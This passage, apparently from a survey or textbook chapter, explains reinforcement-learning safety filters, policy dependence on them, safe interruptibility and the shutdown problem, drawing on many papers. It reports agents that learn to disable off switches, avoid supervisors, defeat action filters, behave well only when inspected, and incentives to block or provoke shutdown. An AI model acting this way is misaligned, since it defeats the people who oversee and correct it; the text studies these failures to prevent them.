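Half a metre from the wall, the filter turns proposals of 0.5, 2 and 5 metres per second into the same movement, so all three earn the same reward. Training adjusts a policy according to differences in reward, so it doesn't favour 0.5 over 5. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), aliasing can also stall training, because if the filter maps most early proposals to the same action, the learner's estimate of future reward stops depending on what the policy proposes.

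A common remedy deducts reward in proportion to the size of the correction. At 0.1 points per metre per second, the deduction would be 0.45 points for the proposal of 5, 0.15 for the proposal of 2, and zero for the proposal of 0.5. Training then pushes the policy towards the safe speed.

A filter also keeps the policy out of situations it would have to handle alone if the filter were removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. The robots crossed three at a time, with a filter on throughout training. Once the filter was removed, collisions occurred in 98.3 per cent of test runs, although every robot reached its goal. The researchers attribute the collisions to aliasing, which led SAC to overvalue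 unsafe proposals.

A second algorithm, which learned only from the actions the robots had carried out, reduced the figure to 8.0 per cent. But when Gadipudi and colleagues put sixteen robots in the arena, the robots collided in every run under both sets of policies. The filtered training data contained no near misses in crowded conditions, so neither set had learned to handle them.

### 880 agents, with the filter on and off

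Researchers also need policies trained without a filter to tell whether the filter made a policy unsafe or merely failed to make it safe. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten in each of 88 set-ups, varying the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Half the set-ups used SAC and half used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from actions the current policy has just taken.

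After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times, both with and without the filter. The researchers count an agent as dependent if its performance drops sharply without the filter.

In the easier task, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. With one exception, PPO agents trained with the filter managed this every time, whether the filter was on or off and whether or not training had penalised interventions. The filter never had to intervene when these agents were tested, so they did not depend on it. The exception was when the researchers replaced PPO's own actions in the training records with the actions carried out. Those agents lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it.

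The harder task was docking a spacecraft. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit fell as the craft approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20. Hamilton and colleagues tried four filters. The table below is for the filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a simple backup controller. If the simulated craft breaks a limit, the backup controller takes over at once. The table gives the percentage of successful dockings by PPO agents in two- and three-dimensional versions of the task.

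| Training | 2D, filter on | 2D, filter off | 3D, filter on | 3D, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73 | 27 | 35 | 27 |
| No filter, speeding penalised | 91 | 93 | 81 | 79 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92 | 34 | 50 | 44 |
| Filter, interventions penalised | 73 | 46 | 89 | 92 |

In 2D, agents trained with the filter and no penalty succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. The agents had learned to move fast. With the filter on, an attempt took 483 steps on average, and the filter intervened in 137 of those steps. With it off, an attempt lasted 176 steps on average, and the craft broke a limit in 148 of them.

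The reward helps explain the haste. A craft that started 125 metres away earned 1.31 points for closing to 20 metres, then gained 1 point for docking or lost 1 for crashing, so it still came out 0.31 points ahead if it crashed.

As the first row of the table shows, agents that had never trained with a filter also did far better with one (73 per cent) than without (27 per cent). Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with a filter, but these agents fail the same on-off test, so the test alone cannot show that training with a filter caused the dependence. Training with the filter left the policies about as reckless on their own as they would have been anyway, and the filter hid the recklessness. Agents trained without a filter but penalised for speeding learned to dock safely alone.

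### What the penalty changed, and what chance did

In the penalised set-ups, a docking agent lost 0.001 points for each step of intervention. With this penalty, the 3D agents' success rate without the filter rose from 44 to 92 per cent. In 2D, it rose only from 34 to 46 per cent, and the success rate with the filter fell from 92 to 73 per cent.

This may be partly because the penalty was small. The filter still intervened in about 108 steps per attempt with the penalised 2D agents, so they lost 0.11 points per attempt, while a successful docking earned about 2.3. Unfiltered agents lost at least 0.1 points for each step in which they were speeding, a hundred times the penalty for a step in which the filter intervened. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to later work.

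How much the agents depended on a filter also varied with its type. Two of the four filters make the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe, instead of handing over to a backup controller. Without a penalty, these filters intervened in 88 per cent of steps in the 2D task, and the agents' success rates fell from 96 per cent with the filters to 23 and 19 per cent without them. With the penalty, the success rates without the filters were 80 and 77 per cent. Another filter switches to the backup controller at a fixed boundary, without simulating ahead. Even with no penalty, the success rate was 85 per cent with this filter and 83 per cent without it.

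Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, and that the random seed determines which agents develop it. They cite the wide spread in the results, but the spread in success rates can't show that the seed matters. Any yes-or-no result that occurs 34 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether every agent succeeds in a third of its attempts or a third of the agents always succeed.

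Their appendix gives better evidence of how much the results vary by chance. For the 2D task, they trained four batches of ten PPO agents with neither filter nor penalty, one batch for each filter type. When tested without a filter, the batches docked in 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent of attempts. The four set-ups appear to have been identical, so chance alone can apparently move a ten-agent average by more than 25 points. The improvement from 34 to 46 per cent may therefore be due to chance. The drop from 92 to 34, measured in the same agents, is much too large to dismiss, and so is the rise from 23 to 80.

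The SAC agents rarely docked in any set-up, so the docking results say little about whether that algorithm is less prone to dependence.

### Teaching a policy to do without its filter

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because its computing time grows with the number of robots. During training they invented situations in which robots were about to collide, so that no robot had to enter them, and trained the policy to copy the filter's response. After this training, the three-robot teams had no collisions without the filter, and teams of sixteen collided in 7.0 per cent of runs. The teams lost some efficiency, with 93.4 per cent of robots in the three-robot teams reaching their goals. In 17 of 18 flights with small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

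They also prove a limit on how far imperfect copying can push a robot into its safety margin, provided the robot can change speed instantly. If the policy never exceeds the filter's permitted approach speed by more than ν, the margin *h* never falls below −ν/α. For example, if α is 1 per second and the excess is at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot intrudes at most 10 centimetres, however long it runs.

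An earlier method, *CBF-RL* (2025), filters an agent's actions during training and also rewards the agent for proposing safer ones. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. But when Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the method to teams of robots with momentum, the robots collided in 23 to 67 per cent of runs.

### The case for leaving the filter on

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a policy needs to be safe without a filter. It recommends training the policy with a safety filter and deploying the two together, and proves that under certain conditions this does not reduce final performance.

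Let Ω\* be the largest set of states from which the machine can avoid failure for ever, and let *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) be the actions in state *s* that are certain to keep it in that set. A filter φ is perfect, or least restrictive, if in every state in Ω\* it meets two conditions:

- φ(*s*, *a*) is in *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) for every proposal *a*, so the filter stops everything unsafe.
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is in *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*), so it changes nothing else.

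Oh and colleagues assume that such a filter exists, that every training run starts inside Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. (There are also some technical conditions on the sets and functions.) Suppose training then produces a policy π that comes within ε of the best possible long-run reward in the filtered environment. Let *V*<sub>φ,π</sub> be the long-run reward of that policy running through the same filter, and *V*\*<sub>safe</sub> the most that any policy that never fails could earn. The theorem is that for every state in Ω\*,

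*V*<sub>φ,π</sub>(*s*) ≥ *V*\*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) − ε

"No asymptotic loss" means that as training continues and ε shrinks towards zero, the filtered policy approaches the best safe performance. The theorem does not cover how long training takes.

The proof depends on the fact that a perfect filter can output every safe action and no others. For any way *f* of scoring actions,

max over all *a* of *f*(φ(*s*, *a*)) = max over safe *a* of *f*(*a*)

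Half a metre from the wall, the best achievable result is the same whether the agent can propose any speed and the filter caps it at 0.5 metres per second, or the agent can choose only speeds up to 0.5. The filter reduces a proposal of 5 metres per second to 0.5, so both proposals work equally well and this aliasing does not harm the final result. For the same reason, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the policy without its filter.

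Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five random seeds. A filter that simulated ahead allowed no safety violations during training, and the policies earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of danger, allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods that trained without a filter.

### Filters that err, change or disappear

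If the filter is imperfect, safety again depends on how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand, and a robot acts ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, about 0.04 unsafe actions an hour get through. If the policy has come to rely on the filter and 30 per cent of its proposals are unsafe, about 11 an hour get through. The filter may also miss a larger share than this, because training can steer a policy towards high-reward actions that the filter wrongly allows.

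Engineers compute many filters from a model of the environment, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a filter gives no protection in a state the model wrongly treats as harmless. A filter also cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly. If a filter wrongly blocks safe actions, it can prevent the policy from reaching the best safe behaviour.

Sometimes no safe action exists, a case the theorem excludes by assuming that the system starts inside Ω\*. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that, in such cases, favours the action with the least predicted harm. In simulations, pushes threatened to send a humanoid robot into a zone representing a person. The robot stayed out of the zone in 85.45 per cent of runs, sometimes by giving up its balance and falling the other way. The filter has no formal guarantee.

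The effects of changing a filter have been studied less. Suppose engineers replace the filter in the wall example with one that allows twice the approach speed, because the new robot has better brakes. A policy that had learned to propose the old permitted speed would keep driving at that speed. A policy that always proposed 5 metres per second would drive twice as fast near walls, even though its parameters had not changed. The theorem covers neither policy until it has trained with the new filter.

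### Policies that cooperate with a filter

Adding a filter only after training can also cause trouble. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this in a game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues trained policies with a filter on and kept the same filter on in play. They write that such a policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The reward did not penalise overrides, but an override tends to spoil whatever the robot was attempting.

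These policies won 76.5 per cent of their simulated games and avoided safety violations in 90.0 per cent. Four other methods trained policies without the filter. Adding it afterwards reduced their violations but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 percentage points, and the best of them still won only 53.5 per cent. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter cut the win rate of the strongest of the four from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent with no gain in safety. That policy kept proposing moves that the filter disrupted.

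Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated driving task. A policy trained with their filter in place scored 19.2, while one that had the filter added only after training scored 9.0 and was slightly less safe.

Agents that cooperate in this way may still depend on the filter. Wu and colleagues report results for their policies only with the filter on, so we don't know how often the robots would fall or collide without it. In the 2D docking task, Hamilton and colleagues' agents also did well with the filter and badly without it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this reliance as the drawback of filtering during training, and recommends adding safety terms to training if the policy is meant to propose safe actions by itself.

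It is acceptable for a policy to depend on a filter, as a car depends on its brakes, if the filter runs on the same machine as the policy, stays on whenever the machine moves and has passed tests against the policy's most dangerous proposed actions. The machine also needs a safe way to respond if the filter fails. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. On Air France 447, the computers withdrew the stall protection in mid-flight and left the aircraft to pilots who rarely flew by hand. Where no safe stop exists, the policy should be able to operate safely without the filter for at least as long as it takes to restore it or land.

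The on-off test that Hamilton and colleagues used is easy to run in a simulator, and developers should run it even if they plan to keep the filter on. A policy that succeeds 92 per cent of the time with its filter and 34 per cent without it may be fit for use, but the operator needs to know the unfiltered success rate before anyone decides that the filter can be switched off for maintenance.

### A person is not a fixed filter

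People who supervise robots and cars correct them much as a filter does, but they meet neither of the theorem's conditions for a perfect filter. They miss some dangerous actions and override some harmless ones. Their corrections also vary over time because they get tired, look away or go home, whereas an automatic filter gives the same answer to the same proposal at any hour.

A policy could still learn if its supervisor occasionally missed a correction at a steady rate, because it could treat the misses as part of a somewhat unreliable environment. Learning is harder when the supervisor's attention fades, because the environment then changes. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the usual guarantees that training will converge require the corrections to stay fixed.

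If a policy makes 20 dangerous proposals an hour and a supervisor catches 99 per cent of them, one gets through every five hours and the system looks safe. If the supervisor tires and catches only 80 per cent, four get through every hour, and if the supervisor leaves, all 20 do, although the policy has not changed. A second policy that makes one dangerous proposal an hour would look only a little better under the alert supervisor, but with nobody watching it would let through one an hour instead of 20.

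Penalties for human takeovers can reduce this dependence, as penalties for interventions did in some of the docking tests, but they may teach a policy to avoid its supervisor. Developers can also withdraw help gradually during training, as UniIntervene++ does for robot arms. A developer who expects the supervisor to leave should measure the policy's performance during unassisted periods, because only those parts of training resemble the conditions in which it will work.

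## Algorithms that ignore interruption and algorithms that learn to avoid it

People can override some learning algorithms thousands of times without changing the behaviour the algorithms settle on. Other algorithms, trained on the same task with the same reward, learn to avoid the places where people override them. Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that one term in the learning rule can determine which of these happens.

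### Interruption as a change of action

Their remedy for the warehouse robot that learned to stay indoors starts by changing how the interruption happens. The button makes the robot carry out a different action, such as driving back inside, instead of changing the robot's surroundings. The data then show that the robot drove back inside and earned the normal reward for doing so.

An interruption scheme has three parts. *I*(*s*) is 1 if the operator interrupts in situation *s* and 0 if not, π<sub>INT</sub> is the rule the robot follows while interrupted, and θ is the probability that the robot obeys the button. If π is the policy the robot is learning, its actual behaviour is

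θ*I*(*s*) π<sub>INT</sub>(*a* | *s*) + [1 − θ*I*(*s*)] π(*a* | *s*)

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any *I* and any π<sub>INT</sub>, some schedule of θ rising towards 1 makes this gap shrink to zero:

(best possible future reward without interruptions) − (future reward of π without interruptions)

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, so the only danger is that interruptions will distort what the robot learns from it. The robot must therefore learn to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

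### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which earns reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, Q-learning changes one entry:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over every action available in *s*′. Sarsa's rule differs in the last term:

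*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of what the robot does. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot does something else.

In a two-step version of the warehouse with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the robot can sort boxes indoors for 0.6 points or go outside for 0. Outside, it can carry a box in for 1 point or return empty-handed for 0. After long training without interruptions, both algorithms assign going out a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot goes out.

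Now it rains, and the operator's button makes the robot return empty-handed. The two rules update the value of going out as follows:

- Sarsa: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45
- Q-learning: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9

Sarsa's estimate has dropped below 0.6, so the robot now prefers to sort boxes. With a smaller learning rate the estimate would fall more slowly, but it would still settle around 0.45 if the operator interrupts half of all trips. Q-learning's estimate doesn't change, because carrying a box is still the best action outside, whatever the operator made the robot do.

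Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change. In their Safe Sarsa, *a*′ is an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even if the operator forced a different one. Under that policy, the robot would nearly always have carried a box, so the estimate stays close to 0.9.

How the log records the interruption matters as much as the learning rule. Suppose the operator picks the robot up by hand while it is trying to carry a box, and the log entry is "carry box, 0 points". Even under Q-learning, the value of carrying a box then falls to 0.5 and the value of going out falls to 0.45.

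Ignoring interruptions also has a drawback, because the Q-learning robot will keep driving out into the rain and the operator will have to keep calling it back. If rain damages the robot, it can learn to avoid rain only if the designer includes the damage in the reward and the robot experiences some of it. An operator who always acts in time prevents that experience, which is one way a policy can come to depend on the person who overrides it.

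### The objective decides the response

Langlois and Everitt generalised this result in 2021 using a model called a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the machine carries out whatever action its policy selects. The modified version adds a function *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that the machine carries out action *a* in situation *s* when its policy is π. The function can represent an operator's button, a safety filter, a worn motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing it to act.

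In an ordinary decision process, several ways of stating the learner's objective lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives come apart once something modifies the actions:

- Reward maximisation tries out whole policies and keeps those that score best. Evolution strategies, which make random changes to a policy and select the winners, work this way. Overrides affect the score, so the learner adapts to them in any way that pays.
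- Q-learning's objective values each situation by its best action, whether or not the machine would be allowed to carry it out. The result is the best policy for a world without overrides.
- Sarsa's objective splits in two. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action carried out, and takes account of future overrides but not of one that affects the present action.

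The warehouse illustrates the last case. Under empirical Sarsa, the robot avoids going outside, but if it is outside it still tries to carry a box, because the entry for that action has kept its full value.

Virtual and empirical Sarsa are both on-policy but respond to interruption in opposite ways, so whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not determine how it responds. Earlier researchers had suspected that it did.

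Langlois and Everitt also distinguish two ways of getting round an override. A learner can steer towards situations where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling a switch. Or it can change its choices so that they don't trigger the override, or even make its policy look harmless to an inspector. Reward maximisation gives a learner an incentive to do both, empirical Sarsa only the first, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa neither. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained action filter.

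### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small tests with opposing requirements. A gridworld is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time.

In the off-switch test, the agent walks down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there until the run ends at 100 steps. A button to one side disables the interruption but makes the walk longer. The designers want the agent to take the direct route even when the detour would score more on average. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, a direct run scores 42 without an interruption and −100 with one, for an average of −29, while the detour always scores 38.

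In the whisky test, the agent can pick up a flask worth 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After it drinks, 90 per cent of its moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want it to foresee the impairment and walk round the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with small neural networks. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press the button that disabled the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, did not press the button but drank the whisky. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, it avoided the whisky.

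Rainbow ignored the switch only because the researchers had changed their code so that it learned from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed. They also limited its updates to looking one step ahead, because with three steps it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step version would probably have learned to disable the switch too, though they don't report trying it. A developer could change how a system responds to override by adjusting a setting that seems to affect only the speed of learning.

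Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with four algorithms that use tables instead of neural networks, on a smaller whisky board.

| Algorithm | Label | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

None of the four did what the designers wanted in both tests. To the learner, an operator's override and a drunken stumble are the same kind of event, since in both the machine does something the policy didn't select. An algorithm either takes account of such events or it doesn't. (Virtual Sarsa's result with the off switch is the least settled. Individual runs switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt put down to a fixed learning rate.)

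A designer can avoid the dilemma by logging the executed action when an operator intervenes and the agent's selected action when the whisky takes effect. Q-learning then ignores the operator and learns to avoid the flask. This works only if somebody knows in advance which changes are corrections and which are damage. If a car's steering pulls to one side, for example, the log may not show whether the driver's hand or a soft tyre caused it.

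In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, a supervisor simulated the policy before letting it act. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and then exploit a flaw in the reward once it was allowed to act.

### What the guarantee requires

*The Veto Variable* (2026) calls safe interruptibility "algorithm-specific and asymptotic". This is fair, because the proofs cover particular learning rules and apply only in the limit of endless training. The main proofs also assume a finite table of situations and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A car cannot meet the second assumption, because it would have to drive into walls infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but no computer could run that agent.

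The need for exploration produces an odd requirement. If the operator always interrupts in some situation, the agent never learns what its own actions there would have led to. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes disobey the button. One of their schedules sets

θ<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 − *c*/log *t*

where *t* counts the steps so far and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about one press in 14 after a million steps. With *c* = 0.1 it would ignore about one in 138. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such slow schedules guard against an operator who interrupts at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Still, few people would accept an emergency stop that fails on purpose, so an engineer would probably keep the stop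 absolute and give up part of the guarantee.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to algorithms that adjust a policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong leave that question open. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, a simple algorithm of this kind, on another small problem and found that it behaved differently from the other four. REINFORCE is related to A2C, which disabled the switch, and to PPO, which Hamilton and colleagues used to train half the agents in their filter experiments.

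The most serious limit, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is that safe interruptibility does not cover an agent that foresees an override. A Q-learning table contains nothing about operators, so the agent cannot plan around them. Hudson (2025) observes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach needs a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal. A system that models its surroundings well enough to predict what people will do has information about both, even if its designers don't want it to.

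*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposed a way to keep an interrupted agent from losing reward. When the operator presses the button, the agent moves into a simulation in which it appears to keep working and earning reward, so it has no lost reward to learn from. But when the operator hands back control, the real robot may be far from its simulated position, so the method needs a careful transition back to the real world as well as a convincing simulation.

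### Several learners on one road

An agent can also learn from interruptions to another agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. Adam can still override his own car, but he is afraid to brake even when he needs to slow down for snow.

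Q-learning does not prevent this if each car learns only from its own actions, because Adam's braking is then part of Bob's environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signalling to every car when any car has been interrupted, and dropping those steps from the training data.

Dropping data can itself introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warned. If operators interrupt only when a robot reaches one particular place, deleting those records makes the place look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no such bias arises if interruptions depend on the situation and the actions but not on what happens next. Real takeovers often break that condition. A driver who grabs the wheel because the car has begun to skid is responding to the outcome, and deleting that moment would remove the skid from the data. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work, noting that a network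 may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions push the agent into.

### Why corrigibility asks for more

Q-learning gives a robot no incentive to disable its off switch or to keep it working. If the switch breaks, nothing in the update rule leads the robot to report the fault. The robot will also take the quickest route to the boxes even if that route runs over the switch's cable.

Soares and colleagues ask for more than indifference. Ideally, their corrigible system also helps its programmers to correct it. Soares and colleagues turned the shutdown part of corrigibility into a mathematical problem. They looked for a utility function, a score for every possible outcome, that makes an agent

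1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. do nothing to prevent the press,
3. do nothing to cause it,
4. build other agents only if those also obey the button, and
5. otherwise do its job.

Giving the agent a fixed score for shutting down fails. Suppose the job is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent averages 6 points if it leaves the button alone and gets 9 if it blocks the button at a 1-point penalty, so it blocks it. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would try to get someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

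Utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traces to his work of 2010, adjusts the score so that the agent gains nothing either way. Let *U*<sub>N</sub> score the normal job, *U*<sub>S</sub> score shutting down, and *a* be the agent's action before anyone decides whether to press. The agent receives *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

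*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*]

and E stands for the average outcome the agent expects. In the example, *f* is 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, and blocking it is worth only 9.

Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when told to and will not give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. They also prove that, until the press, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press the button. The Q-learning robot ignores interruption in much the same way, and in a planning agent this has two bad consequences.

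The agent will not give up any normal work to make a shutdown go well. Suppose it is writing the software for the cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop safely when the button is pressed would lower its score for normal work by 0.01 points. Without that feature, a shutdown would be a disaster, scored at −100. But *f* rises to cover the whole loss, so the agent expects 10.01 points without the safety feature and 10 with it, and it leaves the feature out.

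The agent also has an incentive to arrange for its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 points for heads and 0 for tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so *f* credits the agent with 10 points in both cases. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the agent scores the plan as if it guaranteed heads. Soares and colleagues think a different treatment of "what would have happened" might fix this problem. They find the cranes harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses at shutdown.

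A later proof suggests that better-designed scoring alone won't be enough. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), if an agent maximises the discounted total of a single reward, no choice of that reward can meet all five requirements across a broad class of problems where the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward.

### Proposals since 2025

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has tried changing what the agent compares rather than what it scores. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the theorem behind this approach. An agent that meets six conditions, most of them standard assumptions about rational choice, will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better running than shut down, and cause the press if it expects to do worse. *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws out the implication that patience and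 the ability to tell options apart, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length. It prefers two coins to one if both futures last five steps, but has no preference between a two-step future and a five-step one. It therefore gains nothing by delaying shutdown. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds to choose evenly among the available lengths and to collect as many coins as possible within each. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

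Thorstad objects that this indifference wastes opportunities. In one example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that delays the end and collect a hundred in a long run. An ordinary agent chooses the long run. Thornley's agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it still gets the maximum score because it collects as many coins as possible at each length. Hudson adds that the agent plans for long futures as if they were certain, even when it has almost no chance of surviving a shutdown command.

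Hudson's own proposal changes the agent's incentive while preserving its performance. It lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. The designers reward each action according to what the agent predicts it would earn if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, and it considers only this immediate reward.

With the numbers from the off-switch test and a bonus of 1, the choices compare as follows.

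| Action | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | −29 | 43 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 38 | 38 |
| Press the button first, accept | 38 | 39 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts the interruption. Disabling the switch no longer raises its score, because the score is already calculated as if the agent could refuse without penalty. Hudson proves that the transformation doesn't reduce performance up to an update, for goals that don't include their own preservation, and reports that it worked in gridworlds where standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown.

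The method does not discourage the agent from blocking updates if it loses no reward by doing so, so Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channel always reduces the agent's reward at least slightly. The method also needs to be extended to pass the property on to new agents. Finally, the reward depends on predictions about refusing updates, and an agent that always accepts them gathers little evidence about whether those predictions are right.

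Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this literature assumes, at least where continued operation would be catastrophic. Thorstad argues that a request to stop suggests the person knows of some danger, so an agent that gives weight to people's preferences, or merely to avoiding disaster, should often comply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a related argument in 2017 with a model in which an agent unsure of what a person wants accepts being switched off. Hudson replies that their result applies only if the agent is already trying to serve that person. This objection applies to the systems in the previous sections. A driving policy trained on a penalty for takeovers has no model of what its driver wants, so a takeover registers only as a lower reward.

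### Would a blind agent hand over safely?

An agent that ignores override judges each situation by how well it could continue on its own, but a person who takes over needs a situation that a person can handle. Orseau and Armstrong recognise this difference when they discuss scheduled interruptions. A robot that must stop at 2 a.m. should first get its work into a state where stopping does little harm, and they write that this "may require a completely different solution". Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent doing construction work should drop control of its heavy machinery as soon as it is told to stop, which could endanger people nearby.

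This problem could not appear in the gridworlds, where an interrupted agent harmlessly stands still, but it matters a great deal on a road. For example, a hypothetical car can follow the vehicle ahead at a gap of half a second or two seconds. Both gaps are safe while the car drives itself, because it reacts almost instantly. The short gap earns 10 points per trip and the long gap earns 9. The driver takes over on one trip in five. Crashes after a takeover lose an average of 20 points from the short gap and none from the long gap.

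A learner that ignores takeovers scores the short gap at 10 and the long gap at 9, so it chooses the short gap. A learner that counts takeovers scores the short gap at 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, so it correctly chooses the long gap. But if it can also make takeovers impossible by giving up half a point, the short gap without takeovers scores 9.5 and becomes the best option. Counting bad handovers in the score therefore rewards the learner for preventing handovers.

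A dangerous position can protect an agent from override even without tampering. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an agent can obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible person won't give an instruction that does serious harm. Bob's tailgating car constrained Adam in a similar way. Q-learning gives a car no reason to seek or leave such positions.

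One possible solution is to penalize the car for the state in which it would hand over control, at a rate it cannot influence. In the example, training would deduct a fifth of the expected penalty for a takeover from every trip, whether or not anyone took over. The short gap would then score 6 and the long gap 9, and preventing takeovers would lower each score by half a point. Engineers could estimate the penalty by having people take over at random moments in a simulator. The estimate would have to include slow and distracted drivers, because a car that learned handovers suited only to alert drivers would still leave the others with half a second.

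## Language-model agents that are blocked, interrupted or penalised

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, choose each step of a task. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a command, edit a file or fill in a web form. Other software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. Unlike the Q-learning robot, whose table contained nothing about its operator, a language model receives an override in words, such as "permission denied" or a new message from the user. Training can shape how it responds to those words.

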